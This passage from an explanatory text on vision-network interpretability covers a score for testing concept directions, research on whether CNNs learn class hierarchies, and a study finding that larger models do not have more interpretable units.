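where $h$ is the layer's list of activations, $N$ is the number of photographs and $\#$ means "the number of". If the logit rises for 90 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9. The builder repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the grass to find out which scores could arise by chance.

The score records only the direction of the effect, so a tiny increase in every photograph gives a score of 1. If the layer feeds directly into the final layer, the gradient is the weight vector $w_k$ for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. If all the grass pictures show sunny days, $v$ may partly stand for sunshine.

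Networks also group related classes, although their labels contain no information about which are related. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) counted how often networks confuse each pair of ImageNet classes. In more than 98 per cent of errors, the networks confused one natural thing, such as a plant or animal, with another, or one artefact, such as a vehicle or device, with another. If the two groups were equally large and errors were random, only about half of the errors would stay within a group. Most of the confusions fell within smaller groups inside these two.

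According to Alsallakh and colleagues, this grouping also appears inside the network. The early layers can separate broad groups of classes after a few passes through the training data, while the later layers need many more passes to separate individual classes. The groups match WordNet's hierarchy well, although the network was not trained with it. Based on these findings, they designed a network that takes the hierarchy into account, which reduced the top-5 error of a reference network by more than a third. Neural collapse, where it occurs, would remove such groups from the last layer's features for training images.

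### Whether people can predict what activates a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger and more accurate networks have units that are easier to interpret. It compared nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two had been trained on 400 million captioned images. For each unit, online workers saw images that activate it strongly and images that activate it weakly, either real photographs or generated images. They then judged which of two new photographs activates it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

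With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did no better with larger networks or with networks trained on more data. They scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1, but with photographs most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Generated images helped less than photographs for every network tested with them. No accepted method existed to generate images for vision transformers. Other researchers had developed the standard method largely on InceptionV1, so it may favour that network even though Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the main settings for each one.

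The 80 per cent figure makes units look easier to interpret than they are. The two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range, and people did much worse when the photographs were closer together in that range. This matters for the curve detector, for example, because most of its activations are weak.

*Network Dissection* had seemed to show progress because it found more distinct concepts in ResNet than in VGG, GoogLeNet or AlexNet. The two results are compatible, because a layer with more units can match more concepts even if its average unit is no easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought larger networks might need less superposition and so have clearer units, but they found no sign of this. They tested only single units, so a network whose interpretable features are combinations of units could have clear features and still do badly on their test.

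Even in InceptionV1, researchers can explain only some of the units. By 2020, Olah's group thought it understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, but spent months. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, which suggests that different networks learn some of the same features, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal. Not every unit needs all seven tests, but a name based on a visualisation and a few photographs has much weaker support than the name "curve detector".
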